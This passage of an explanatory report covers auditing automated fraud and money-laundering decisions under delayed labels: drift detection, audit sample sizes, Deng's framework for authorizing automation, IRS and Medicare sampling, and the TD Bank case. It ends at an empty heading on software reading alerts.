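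In the experiments, all the slow labels were correct and arrived after seven days, or 15 in some tests. But at Ant, a third of the fraud labels were still missing after 30 days. If a company with similar delays treated undisputed payments as honest after a month, it would mislabel about a third of the frauds that were eventually reported in its training data. A longer wait would reduce these errors but make the training data older. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did not test delays of that length, so the benefit of their design at a company like Ant is uncertain.

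The quick labels also leave out payments with low scores, because investigators never call about them. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when investigators spend a few of their 100 daily checks on payments that the model's scores would not have selected. Such checks can reveal kinds of fraud that the model has not learned to detect, but each one uses up a call that might have caught a known kind. Checking only random payments would catch little fraud. About 0.2 percent of the payments in their data were fraudulent, so 100 random checks a day would find one fraud every five days on average. The number of random checks a bank needs to measure its errors is a separate question of sampling.

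### Noticing that the fraud has changed

Fraudsters change their methods, so a model that worked in spring may fail by autumn. Engineers call a change in the data "drift". Several standard drift detectors track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it goes up. To measure that rate, they need labels showing which transactions were fraudulent. In card fraud those labels arrive late, which delays the alarm.

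Incomplete labels can also hide a rise in fraud completely. Suppose a company normally has 1,000 frauds a week, and fraudsters find a trick that raises the number to 1,500. With Ant's delays, the company will know of about 983 of the 1,500 after 30 days. On a chart next to older weeks with complete labels, the bad week will look slightly better than normal.

The company can solve this by comparing weeks at the same age. After 30 days, it would normally know of about 655 frauds from a given week, so 983 is clearly a bad sign. This works only if the delays are stable, and they vary a little. Ant had 67 percent of its fraud labels for April within 30 days, but 64 percent for May. Even with a perfect correction, the company would have found out about the trick a month after it first worked.

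Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, suggest using the model's own estimates in place of the missing labels. If the model gives a payment a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent, the payment counts as a tenth of a fraud until its label arrives. The method depends on those probabilities being accurate. If the model has stopped detecting a type of fraud, it will give those payments low probabilities, and the estimate of its performance will be too optimistic. In tests on real data, the method in some settings recovered the share of frauds caught, but it only partly corrected the other measures, including the share of alerts that were right.

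Prati and de Faria also warn against mistaking a change in the amount of fraud for a change in the quality of the model. For example, a model might flag half of all frauds and 0.4 percent of honest payments. With 200 frauds in 100,000 payments, it flags 100 frauds and about 400 honest payments, so 20 percent of its alerts are right. If the number of frauds doubles, it flags 200 frauds and still about 400 honest payments, so 33 percent of its alerts are right, even though the model has not improved. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues saw this pattern in their data, where all their models did best in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend tracking both the share of frauds that the model catches and the share of honest payments that it correctly leaves alone.

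Because labels are so slow, companies also watch proxies, which are measurements that need no labels. A common one is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how payments are spread over a set of categories now with how they were spread before:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If payments from new devices rise from 10 to 30 percent of the total, the PSI is 0.27. The usual rule in finance is to treat anything above 0.2 as a significant change, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026). Other proxies include the spread of the model's scores, its confidence, the number of payments it rejects and how often two models disagree.

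A proxy can show within hours that the payments look different, but not whether the difference matters. Holiday shopping changes spending habits without making a model useless, and with enough data even trivial changes become statistically significant. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test of this kind raised an alarm and none of the alarms mattered in practice.

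Proxies can also miss the most dangerous change, in which payments look the same but more of them are fraudulent. Suppose one in 5,000 small grocery payments was fraudulent last month and one in 500 is this month, because thieves have learned to imitate ordinary shoppers. If the number of grocery payments, their size and the devices used stay the same, so does every proxy calculated from them. Researchers call this concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answer.

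Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 online payments by altering the data in known ways. The proxies detected every change that affected the inputs and missed the changes that affected only which payments were fraudulent. In the companion paper, which used 1.37 million loans, altering only the outcomes did not change the proxies at all. Solozobov is an independent researcher and these are preprints, but that result does not require much trust, because a number calculated without the outcomes cannot change when only the outcomes change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) makes the same point about monitoring in general. It proposes testing a model before release on artificial data in which a particular link is gradually weakened, to find out how much change the model can take. A bank could use such tests to learn which changes would harm its model,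 but not to detect when one has begun.

The investigators' calls may not help with the grocery payments either, since the model gives them low scores and nobody checks them. Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier research in which random checks were better at finding changes far from the cases a model considers doubtful. Without some random checks, the bank has to wait for its customers to complain.

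Fraudsters get feedback much faster than banks do. Han and colleagues trace an apparent case of evasion in which someone had a card rejected, then tried another card from the same device. After a second rejection, they changed both the card and the device, and the third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first. They knew immediately when an attempt had failed, while the bank might wait three months to learn whether the approval was a mistake.

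### What a wrongful decline costs

An honest customer may also try another card after a rejection. In their case study, Han and colleagues included honest histories that resembled evasion, because the two can be hard to tell apart. A wrongful decline can therefore lead to another, because trying a different card makes the customer look more like a thief.

Ant keeps its intervention budget small because interventions inconvenience honest customers. It also monitors false declines during its experiments, but Han and colleagues publish neither figures for them nor an estimate of what each one costs. The first-stage results still allow a rough estimate of the cost per false decline above which the system would do more harm than good.

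This example again assumes that 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, the rate in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, though Ant's rate may differ. With a budget of 500 interventions, a model that catches 29.8 percent of frauds stops about 60 of them and interrupts 440 honest payments. If each fraud would have cost $100, the model prevents $6,000 of losses, so it is worth using if an interrupted honest payment costs less than about $13.60 on average. The old model, which caught 7.4 percent of frauds, would have stopped 15 and interrupted 485 honest payments, for a break-even cost of about $3.10. With the same budget, the better model stops about four times as many frauds but interrupts only about 9 percent fewer honest payments.

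The same reasoning applies to a single payment. If L is the loss from approving a fraud and c is the cost of declining an honest payment, the bank should decline when the probability of fraud is above

c ÷ (c + L)

With L at $100 and c at $5, the threshold is about 5 percent. If wrongful declines make some customers switch banks, so that c averages $50, the threshold rises to 33 percent. The bank can learn a good deal about L from chargebacks, but nothing about c. It may also underestimate c because part of the harm falls on others. The shop loses a sale, and the customer may be left at a petrol station without another way to pay.

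The harm also depends on what happens when the system suspects a payment. In the design of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, the model checks payments after approval, so a false positive takes an investigator's time and leads to a phone call, but the customer keeps the purchase, as a thief would if the payment were fraudulent. Declining suspected payments stops the thief but also blocks legitimate customers, and whether they can correct the mistake depends on how easily they can confirm who they are and try again.

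A bank can find out how often its model wrongly declines payments by approving a small random share of those it would decline. In the example above, the bank might approve one in 50 of the 500 payments, or ten. About nine would be honest and one fraudulent, so the experiment would cost roughly $120 in fraud for every 100,000 payments. The bank would still have to wait about three months for most of the labels before it could count the honest payments.

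## What a sample of past decisions can prove

An audit sample is a subset of past decisions that people examine closely. A bank takes one when it approves a few random payments that it would normally decline, to see how many were honest. Auditors can pick the decisions at random or by risk, but either way they have to draw conclusions about all the decisions from the small part they examine. How much they can conclude depends on how many decisions they check, how they pick them and how long ago the system made them.

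### How many clean audits it takes

Suppose an auditor checks 100 random suspensions at the online marketplace and finds no mistakes. The program may be very good, or the auditor may have been lucky. If a share α of all suspensions are wrong, the probability that n random checks find no mistakes is (1 − α)^n. With 2 percent of suspensions wrong, an auditor would still find no mistakes in 100 checks 13 percent of the time.

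To make such luck unlikely, the auditor sets this probability to a small value δ and solves for n:

n = log(δ) ÷ log(1 − α)

With δ at the usual 5 percent and α at 2 percent, n is 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 clean audits. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 2 percent, meaning that a program with an error rate of 2 percent or more would pass the test at most 5 times in 100. The probability that this particular program's error rate is below 2 percent need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how good the program was likely to be before the audit.

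| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of clean audits needed to rule out a given error rate with 95% confidence is about 3 divided by that rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The number hardly depends on how many decisions the system has made, so 149 clean audits support nearly the same bound for ten million suspensions as for ten thousand.

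A test that allows no errors also fails many good programs. A program with an error rate of 1 percent, half the limit, would get through 149 audits without an error only 22 percent of the time. The auditor can allow for some errors by taking a larger sample. 236 audits with at most one error support the same claim, as do 313 with at most two. The auditor has to choose the sample size beforehand, because starting with 149 and adding audits until the result is good enough gives a bad program several chances to pass.

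Clean results are much weaker evidence when errors are rare. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calculated how much 520 clean tests should change an evaluator's view of an AI model. In one case, the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that the model does harm 1 percent of the time or 0.5 percent. After 520 clean tests, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it falls only to about 43 percent. In that second case, a single harmful output would be stronger evidence than the 520 clean ones.

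*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) deals with this problem in language models that write code. Researchers wanted to know whether extra training had made a certain failure rarer, but 2,000 runs of each model typically produced no failures. By the formula, that rules out a rate above 0.15 percent but can't show which model is better. The paper proposes altering the model so that the failure becomes common, measuring it there and working back to the original rate. Researchers can do this because they can change the model and run it again, but a bank cannot do it with payments that it has already approved.

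### The chance of catching a fault

A sample can also work as an alarm. Suppose auditors check a random share q of all decisions, and the system has made k bad ones. Each bad decision escapes the sample with probability 1 − q, and all of them escape with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Bad decisions | Chance of catching at least one, checking 1% | Checking 10% |
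|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |

If the system has made 300 bad decisions, a 1 percent sample will include three of them on average. Somebody then has to work out what the three have in common and search the records for the other 297. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad decision they see. If they miss half, the system has to make about 600 bad decisions before the chance of noticing one reaches 95 percent.

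On average, auditors who check a share q of decisions find the first bad one after the system has made 1 ÷ q of them. If each does harm h, the average harm by then is

h ÷ q

This figure doesn't depend on the system's speed, although a faster system reaches it sooner. With a 1 percent sample, the marketplace will have wrongly suspended 100 sellers on average before the auditors see one of those cases. At $500 each, that is $50,000, which the marketplace can repay. If a public agency's program wrongly evicts people, auditors sampling at the same rate will find the first mistake after about 100 families have lost their homes.

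Random sampling is therefore good at finding common faults that each do little harm, but it often misses rare, grave ones. Checking more decisions helps but soon becomes expensive. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of five bad decisions, auditors would have to check 45 percent of all decisions. At the hypothetical platform where ten people could check 1 percent of each day's decisions, this would take about 470 people. Dangerous decisions this rare need a different safeguard, such as a hard limit or approval beforehand.

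Label delay slows the alarm further. Prati and de Faria derive how many decisions must be made before auditors can expect to have seen a rare case. If 0.2 percent of payments are fraudulent and a bank audits a random 1 percent, it takes about 150,000 payments to reach a 95 percent chance of auditing at least one fraud, plus the payments made while the bank waits for that fraud's label.

This calculation assumes that bad cases are spread evenly over time, but they often come in bursts. Prati and de Faria simulated a type of case that made up about 8 percent of a stream. If such cases arrived independently, fewer than 1 percent of stretches of 60 decisions would contain none. When they came in bursts, 57.6 percent contained none. An auditor who checks one day's decisions each month can easily miss a fault that lasts an afternoon. Spreading the same number of checks over the whole month gives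 a better chance of catching it.

### Random and risk-targeted samples

Auditors who mainly want to find errors check the decisions with the highest risk scores. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and the auditors can check 500. A random sample will contain about five errors. The 500 riskiest decisions may contain 60, so 60 people get their money or accounts back instead of five. But if the auditors apply the 12 percent error rate in the risky sample to the whole system, they will overestimate its error rate by a factor of 12. They also learn nothing about the 9,500 decisions with lower scores, which contain another 40 errors.

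The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both kinds of sample. It audits about 15,000 random tax returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It separately audits returns that look likely to yield money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), which has co-authors from the IRS, compares ways of choosing which returns to audit, using random audits from 2006 to 2014. The researchers treated each year's audited returns as a complete population and used each method to select 600 of them, with the results available a year later. They repeated this 20 times with different subsets of the data.

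| How the method picked returns | Unreported tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| At random, but favouring high predictions | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Bias is how far the estimate of average unreported tax was from the true value, averaged over the 20 repetitions, and spread is how much the estimate varied between repetitions. Targeting found more than three times as much money as random selection and audited fewer honest taxpayers. Its estimate came from a model trained on the audited returns and varied little, but it was consistently off by about 16 percent. A small spread can make such an estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

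The method in the last row gives every return some chance of selection, gives riskier returns a higher chance, and records each chance. When the IRS estimates the total, a return that had a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten returns, and one that had a 1 in 100 chance counts as a hundred. This weighting removes the bias in theory and nearly did so in the experiment. It also makes the estimate less stable, because a single large error on a return that counts as a hundred can change the total a lot. The method comes close to doing both jobs with one budget, but only because its selection is still partly random. Weighting cannot correct for low-risk decisions that have no chance of selection.

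The way auditors are paid can also influence what they look at. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses contractors to recover wrong payments, and by law they receive a share of what they recover. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in a report using 2013 data that this had raised questions about the focus of their reviews. An auditor on commission has little reason to check small payments or to look for people whom Medicare underpaid.

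Medicare measures its error rate separately, with a random sample. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, reports on its page *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* that 6.55 percent of traditional Medicare spending, or $28.83 billion, was improper in the 2025 estimate. The rate is based on about 37,700 claims, according to the counts in CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025). CMS sorts claims into groups, including by type of service, and draws a random sample from each. Medical equipment and supplies make up about 23 percent of the sampled claims but only about 2 percent of spending. Sampling this small group more heavily than its share of spending lets CMS measure the group's error rate, which is 24 percent.

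Even a well-designed random sample measures only what reviewers can recognise. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the improper payment rate is not a measure of fraud. For most improper payments across CMS's programmes, the paperwork was too incomplete for a reviewer to tell whether the payment was right. CMS also cautions that the payments reviewers counted as correct may include fraud they did not notice, so a claim with convincing false records would lower the published error rate.

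### Why old audits need an assumption

CMS dated its fact sheet 15 January 2026, but the 6.55 percent figure came from Medicare claims from July 2023 to June 2024, so the newest claims were more than 18 months old. For Medicare's drug plans, CMS based the 2025 rate on payments from calendar year 2023. Such figures can describe a past year accurately, but using them to judge a system today requires assuming that not much has changed since.

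Deng (2026) makes this assumption explicit in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, a paper on when a bank has enough evidence to let a fraud model approve or block payments by itself. A model's score can rank payments by risk, but the bank also needs evidence that the error rate among the payments it automates is acceptable now.

Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee this on their own. Suppose a bank automatically approves payments with low scores, and every audit so far has come back clean. Today's low-score payments could all be honest, or they could all be fraudulent because thieves have just learned how to get low scores. The bank doesn't yet know which payments are fraudulent, so its records are identical in both cases, and any rule that approves the payments in one case will approve them in the other. Without an assumption about how fast risk can change, the bank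 can't conclude anything about current risk from old audits. Sudden change may be unlikely, but the bank can't rule it out from its records.

In Deng's framework, the bank must therefore state in advance the fastest rise in the error rate that it considers possible, L. Multiplying L by the average age of the audits gives an allowance for staleness, ρ, which uses up part of the acceptable error rate. The number of clean audits needed becomes

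n = log(δ) ÷ log(1 − (α − ρ))

If the limit on the error rate is 2 percent, it takes 149 clean audits of recent decisions to show that the rate is within it. If the audits are older and the rate may have risen by 1 percentage point since then, it takes 299. For a possible rise of 1.9 points, it takes 2,995. If the rate may have risen by 2 points or more, no number of old audits is enough.

In card fraud, audit evidence can quickly become too old to support automatic approval. Suppose a bank authorizes automatic approval only under a 2 percent fraud limit, waits 90 days for labels, and combines audits from 30 consecutive days, so that their average age is 104.5 days. If the fraud rate can rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the bank must allow for a rise of about 1.05 points and needs 313 clean audits. If the rate can rise by 0.02 points a day, the allowance is 2.09 points, which exceeds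 the limit, so the bank can't authorize automatic approval. Combining fewer days would make the evidence slightly more recent, but the 90-day wait alone would still require an allowance of 1.8 points.

### From audits to permission

Before using Deng's framework, a bank sets its limits, for example that at most 2 percent of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent and at most 5 percent of automatically blocked ones legitimate. It also sets L before seeing any audit results. The model's scores then divide payments into those it might approve, those it might block and those for people to review, with up to 40 candidate thresholds for each automatic action. In each period, the bank goes through these steps:

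1. It picks payments for audit at random, all with the same probability.
2. It uses only audits whose labels have arrived.
3. For each threshold, it counts the audits and errors in a time window that it chose beforehand and works out their average age.
4. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate and adds the allowance for staleness. It authorizes the threshold only if the total is within the limit.
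5. It chooses the authorized thresholds that automate the most payments. If approval and blocking would overlap, it turns off automatic blocking.
6. It sends all other payments to human reviewers. Audits of automated payments count towards the same workload.

Deng gives an example from one day of online shopping payments. The bank has 6,643 usable audits of low-score payments, with an average age of about 15 days. Of these payments, 85 were fraudulent, or 1.28 percent. The upper bound on the fraud rate is 1.906 percent, and the allowance for change is zero because the example assumes none, so the threshold passes. The model approves 2,777 of the day's payments and people decide the other 490. People also audit 308 of the approved payments, so they review 798 in total, or 24.4 percent of the day's payments. Of the approved payments, 1.48 percent later turned out to be fraudulent.

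The bound is only 0.094 percentage points below the limit, so the bank would have had to refuse this threshold if it thought the fraud rate could rise by more than about 0.006 points a day. It might still have authorized a stricter threshold that let fewer payments through.

The upper bound is well above the 1.28 percent in the audits partly because the framework repeatedly tests many thresholds, and each test could be passed by luck. Deng therefore divides the permitted 5 percent risk of a wrong authorization among all thresholds, both actions and all periods. Under this rule, with fresh evidence and a 2 percent limit, a bank with 40 thresholds per action would need 390 clean audits for its first decision and 846 for its hundredth, compared with 149 for a single test.

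### What more audits cost

Audits provide the evidence for automation but take up the time of the people automation should relieve. Deng measured this trade-off on a public dataset of online payments, with labels arriving after three days. The split below between ordinary reviews and audits follows from the published totals.

| Payments audited at random | Payments people review in total | Too uncertain to automate | Audits of automated payments |
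|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

Raising the audit rate from 5 to 10 percent reduces people's work, because the extra evidence lets the model take over more payments than the audits add. Above 10 percent, people spend more time checking automated payments than the additional automation saves them. The best rate varies between datasets, and the difference between 5 and 10 percent is small. Elsewhere in the paper, Deng gives 24.1 percent instead of 23.2 for the same audit rate and delay.

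Automation fell when labels took longer to arrive. On two days of European card payments with a 10 percent audit rate, the framework could authorize an automatic action 25.4 percent of the time when labels arrived immediately, 12.1 percent with a three-hour delay and 2.9 percent with a seven-hour delay. On a dataset of Bitcoin transactions with a 20 percent audit rate, automation fell from 75.3 to 42.4 percent of transactions as the delay rose from zero to seven time steps.

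The assumed speed of change made an even bigger difference:

| Assumed rise per period, as a share of the error limit | Online payments automated | Card payments automated | Bitcoin transactions automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

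A period is a day for the online payments and an hour for the card payments, so the columns are not directly comparable. For the online payments, a rise of 2.5 percent of the limit is 0.05 percentage points a day. That seemingly small change in the assumption reduces automation from most payments to almost none.

A bank has no reliable way to find the right value. Deng tried to derive it from earlier audits in the same datasets, but those audits were so sparse that the typical upper bounds on change for automatic approval were 8 to 16 times the error limit. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates for AI agents hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

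A bank that wants more automation will be tempted to assume a low rate of change. In a simulation where the true error rate was 5 percent above the limit, assuming no change led to a wrong authorization in up to 99.96 percent of trials. Assuming half the true rate of change led to one in up to 61 percent of trials, and assuming the true rate led to one in about 4 percent. Assuming one and a half times the true rate almost eliminated wrong authorizations, but it cut the chance of authorizing a safe system from 29.5 to 1.2 percent on average.

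A rule such as "stop automating if risk could rise by a tenth of the limit per period" would not work everywhere either. Deng predicted that assuming such a rise would end all automation on a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank account applications. Deng reports that this prediction failed and that 99.2 percent of applications remained automated, because the evidence was only about one period old and well within the limit.

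The framework limits the number of errors but not their cost. Among automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the payments, so a bank that stayed within its error limit could still lose more than it expected. The results also depend on the model. With a simpler model, the share of online payments decided automatically fell from 84.4 to 35.6 percent.

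All of this comes from a preprint by a single author, who simulated the audits and the label delays on public datasets. Every simulated audit gives the answer recorded in the dataset, while a human auditor may be tired, rushed or deceived. A real bank would also struggle to audit blocked payments because of selective labels. The proof and the formulas don't depend on these datasets, but we still don't know how much work the framework would save a bank. In Deng's comparison, a simpler method that made no allowance for staleness required less human review on all three datasets in the table.

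The averages also don't show the days when reviewers could not keep up. For the card payments, people had to review 46 percent of transactions on average, but in at least one period in 20 the framework authorized nothing and they had to review all of them. Deng counts these reviews but does not model the queue that would form if a bank had only enough staff for an average day.

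## Alerts that outnumber the reviewers: money-laundering monitoring

Banks that monitor accounts for money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income, can easily flag more suspicious cases than their staff can review. Their software lets nearly every payment through, then searches for suspicious ones and passes them to staff. Cases that staff haven't reviewed wait in an alert backlog, and the customers concerned can keep moving money.

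### From payment to report

The US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank admitted in the 2024 case against it, describes the usual process at a large American bank. Software runs payments through "scenarios", which are rules such as "flag any account that receives $10,000 in transfers within five days". A payment or series of payments that fits a scenario produces an alert. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or passes it on for a fuller investigation. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Police and prosecutors can use the report, but the bank rarely hears whether it helped.

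FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the same case, gives the deadlines. A bank generally has 30 days to file a SAR after it first detects facts that may call for one. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000 within 15 days, whether or not they are suspicious. Because the 30 days start at detection, they don't limit how long laundering can continue before the bank notices it.

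Reviewing alerts mainly produces information for the authorities. A suspicious activity report (SAR) does not stop a payment or bring the money back. The bank may close the account, and the authorities may make an arrest, but both take time.

The law also forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. According to the National Law Review's *SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communication*, five US agencies clarified in September 2026 that banks may discuss the underlying payments with customers and say that an account closure could be related to suspected fraud, as long as they don't reveal that a SAR exists. Unlike someone whose card is wrongly declined, an innocent customer cannot dispute a report they have never heard of, so the bank has little chance of learning that it was wrong.

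### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 100 of a million transactions are laundering, and that a bank's system catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones. It produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. The share of alerts that are right, called precision, is

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Analysts have to read about 112 alerts for every real case. The system is fairly accurate on any single transaction, but there are so many legitimate transactions that wrongly flagging 1 percent of them produces far more false alerts than real ones. Catching all 100 bad transactions would raise precision only to 1 percent. Halving the rate of false flags would nearly double it, to 1.8 percent.

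People in the industry often put the share of false alerts at 90 to 95 percent. To match that in this example with the same catch rate, the system could flag only about 0.08 to 0.17 percent of legitimate transactions. The share also depends on what counts as false. A bank that counts every alert that doesn't lead to a SAR is measuring its analysts' opinions. The system looks worse than it is if tired analysts close real cases, and better if nervous ones report everything. The share also leaves out laundering that never set off an alert.

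An analyst who closed every alert in the example without looking, like the clerk who approves everything unread, would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

### How a backlog grows

If 10,000 alerts arrive each day and the staff can review 8,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 a day. After 90 days it contains 180,000 alerts, or 22.5 days of work for the whole team. If analysts take the oldest alerts first, one that arrives on day 90 waits more than three weeks before anyone opens it.

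Hiring 25 percent more analysts at that point only stops the backlog from growing. To clear it over the next 90 days, the bank needs to review 12,000 alerts a day, which takes 50 percent more staff than it started with. The alternative is to reduce the number of alerts, and a bank can do that in several ways:

| Way out | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Raise the thresholds that set off alerts | Laundering in amounts below the new threshold |
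| Close old alerts in bulk | Real cases among them, which the records will show as harmless |
| Leave some kinds of transaction unmonitored | All laundering that uses them |
| Let software do the first review | The real cases that the software wrongly closes |

Any of these can make sense, since a threshold may be too low and some alerts need only a glance. But they all shrink the backlog whether or not the bank is missing more crime, so a manager who watches only the backlog cannot tell whether monitoring has improved or worsened.

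### How TD Bank kept its alerts down

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. It admitted the Department of Justice's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied the further findings in FinCEN's order.

TD set up its monitoring system in 2008 with standard scenarios from the vendor. From about 2011, the system did not monitor most checks, transfers between accounts at TD, or any domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries wages and bill payments between American banks. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion went unmonitored. That was 92 percent of TD's transactions and 74 percent of their value. If laundering had been equally common among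 monitored and unmonitored transactions, a system that caught 90 percent of the bad transactions it checked would have caught about 7 percent of the total.

Employees repeatedly pointed out the gap. In 2012 they proposed scenarios for domestic ACH payments, but an executive rejected the proposal. Another employee tried again in 2019 and 2020, also without success.

Budget limits were a large part of the reason. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget the same from year to year, which they called a "flat cost paradigm". The anti-money-laundering unit spent less on its US work in 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26 percent. Since every alert takes an analyst's time, managers came to judge a scenario by how many alerts it would add. For payments involving high-risk countries, they approved only changes that would not increase false positives. FinCEN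 found that adding all the missing countries to the cash-machine scenarios would have raised monthly alerts from those scenarios by more than 250 percent.

The Department of Justice says that TD added no monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. According to FinCEN's order, TD added a dozen between 2013 and 2015, so it may have stopped adding them slightly later, but the two accounts agree on the years that followed.

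### Monitoring that could hardly produce an alert

TD's treatment of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a bank can monitor transactions in name only. TD launched Zelle in 2017 and in 2020 added it to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged personal accounts that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD limited personal Zelle payments to $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer sending money would have set off an alert only by using nearly all of that limit within five days. TD told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle, though it expected fewer than ten alerts a month. Its customers moved more than $75 billion through the service from 2017 to 2023.

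A bank can find out whether a threshold is too high by examining activity just below it. If much of that activity deserved a SAR, the threshold should be lowered. This "below-the-line" testing audits a sample of the cases that the system did not flag. The officer responsible for TD's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act described the method to a committee in 2018, after another bank had got into trouble partly for abandoning it. By then TD had almost stopped doing it too. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

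Sampling worked at TD at least once, but managers ignored the result. In 2019, staff discovered 1.6 million customers whom the bank had never rated for risk. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. According to FinCEN, a committee of executives recommended against going back through them, partly because the work would compete with other projects.

### The backlog that moved

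Even though TD monitored so few transactions, it could not keep up with the alerts. In 2018 it had more than 70,000 alerts waiting, and analysts handled fewer than 60 percent of alerts on time. Thousands went uninvestigated for almost a year. When a senior executive expressed concern in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering suggested looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD brought the backlog under control in 2020 by adding staff, overtime and contractors, although employees complained that the contractors' work was shoddy.

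As investigators worked through the old alerts, they found more customers whose accounts TD wanted to close, and requests to close accounts began to pile up. Until about the summer of 2019, one employee reviewed all such requests for retail accounts. In one case, investigators asked in October 2018 to close the accounts of a brokerage with over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity, but TD did not close them until July 2019. From 2018 to 2021, more than $5 billion flowed into the accounts of customers the bank had already decided to drop.

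The largest of three laundering networks that used TD could have been detected without sophisticated analysis. Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021, often by carrying large amounts of cash into branches. In 2011 TD had switched off its monitoring scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but they stayed off until late 2022. Branch employees still noticed the activity, and one store manager told another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Others sent internal referrals, until a manager in the investigations unit told them to stop for six months because the people involved were already under investigation. Some employees concluded that the activity must be acceptable.

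Sze also bribed employees with more than $57,000 in gift cards. Regular reports to the top of the compliance department still listed companies in his network among the bank's biggest users of cash. The officer who received the reports later said she had not read them closely because she thought other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. Her only recorded comment during this period was a request to receive the report quarterly instead of monthly.

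### What TD paid

The criminal case ended with a fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452 million, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN added a penalty of $1.3 billion. Two bank regulators also imposed penalties, $450 million from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and $123.5 million from the Federal Reserve, ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. These sums total $3.76 billion, but the authorities credited some payments against others, so TD had to pay about $3.09 billion, or about 16 months of its profit at the 2023 rate.

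TD also agreed to cap the assets of its US banks at $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). It agreed to independent monitors for three years under the plea and four years under FinCEN's order. An outside consultant must review old transactions and file the reports that TD missed, which FinCEN said should have covered about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. These reports may still help prosecutors, but some will arrive years after the money left the bank.

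The repairs also showed how much work TD's low alert numbers had hidden. The bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. It had earlier estimated that it would need almost three times as many people to handle the alerts from its new monitoring system, which covers far more transactions.

### Letting software read the alerts

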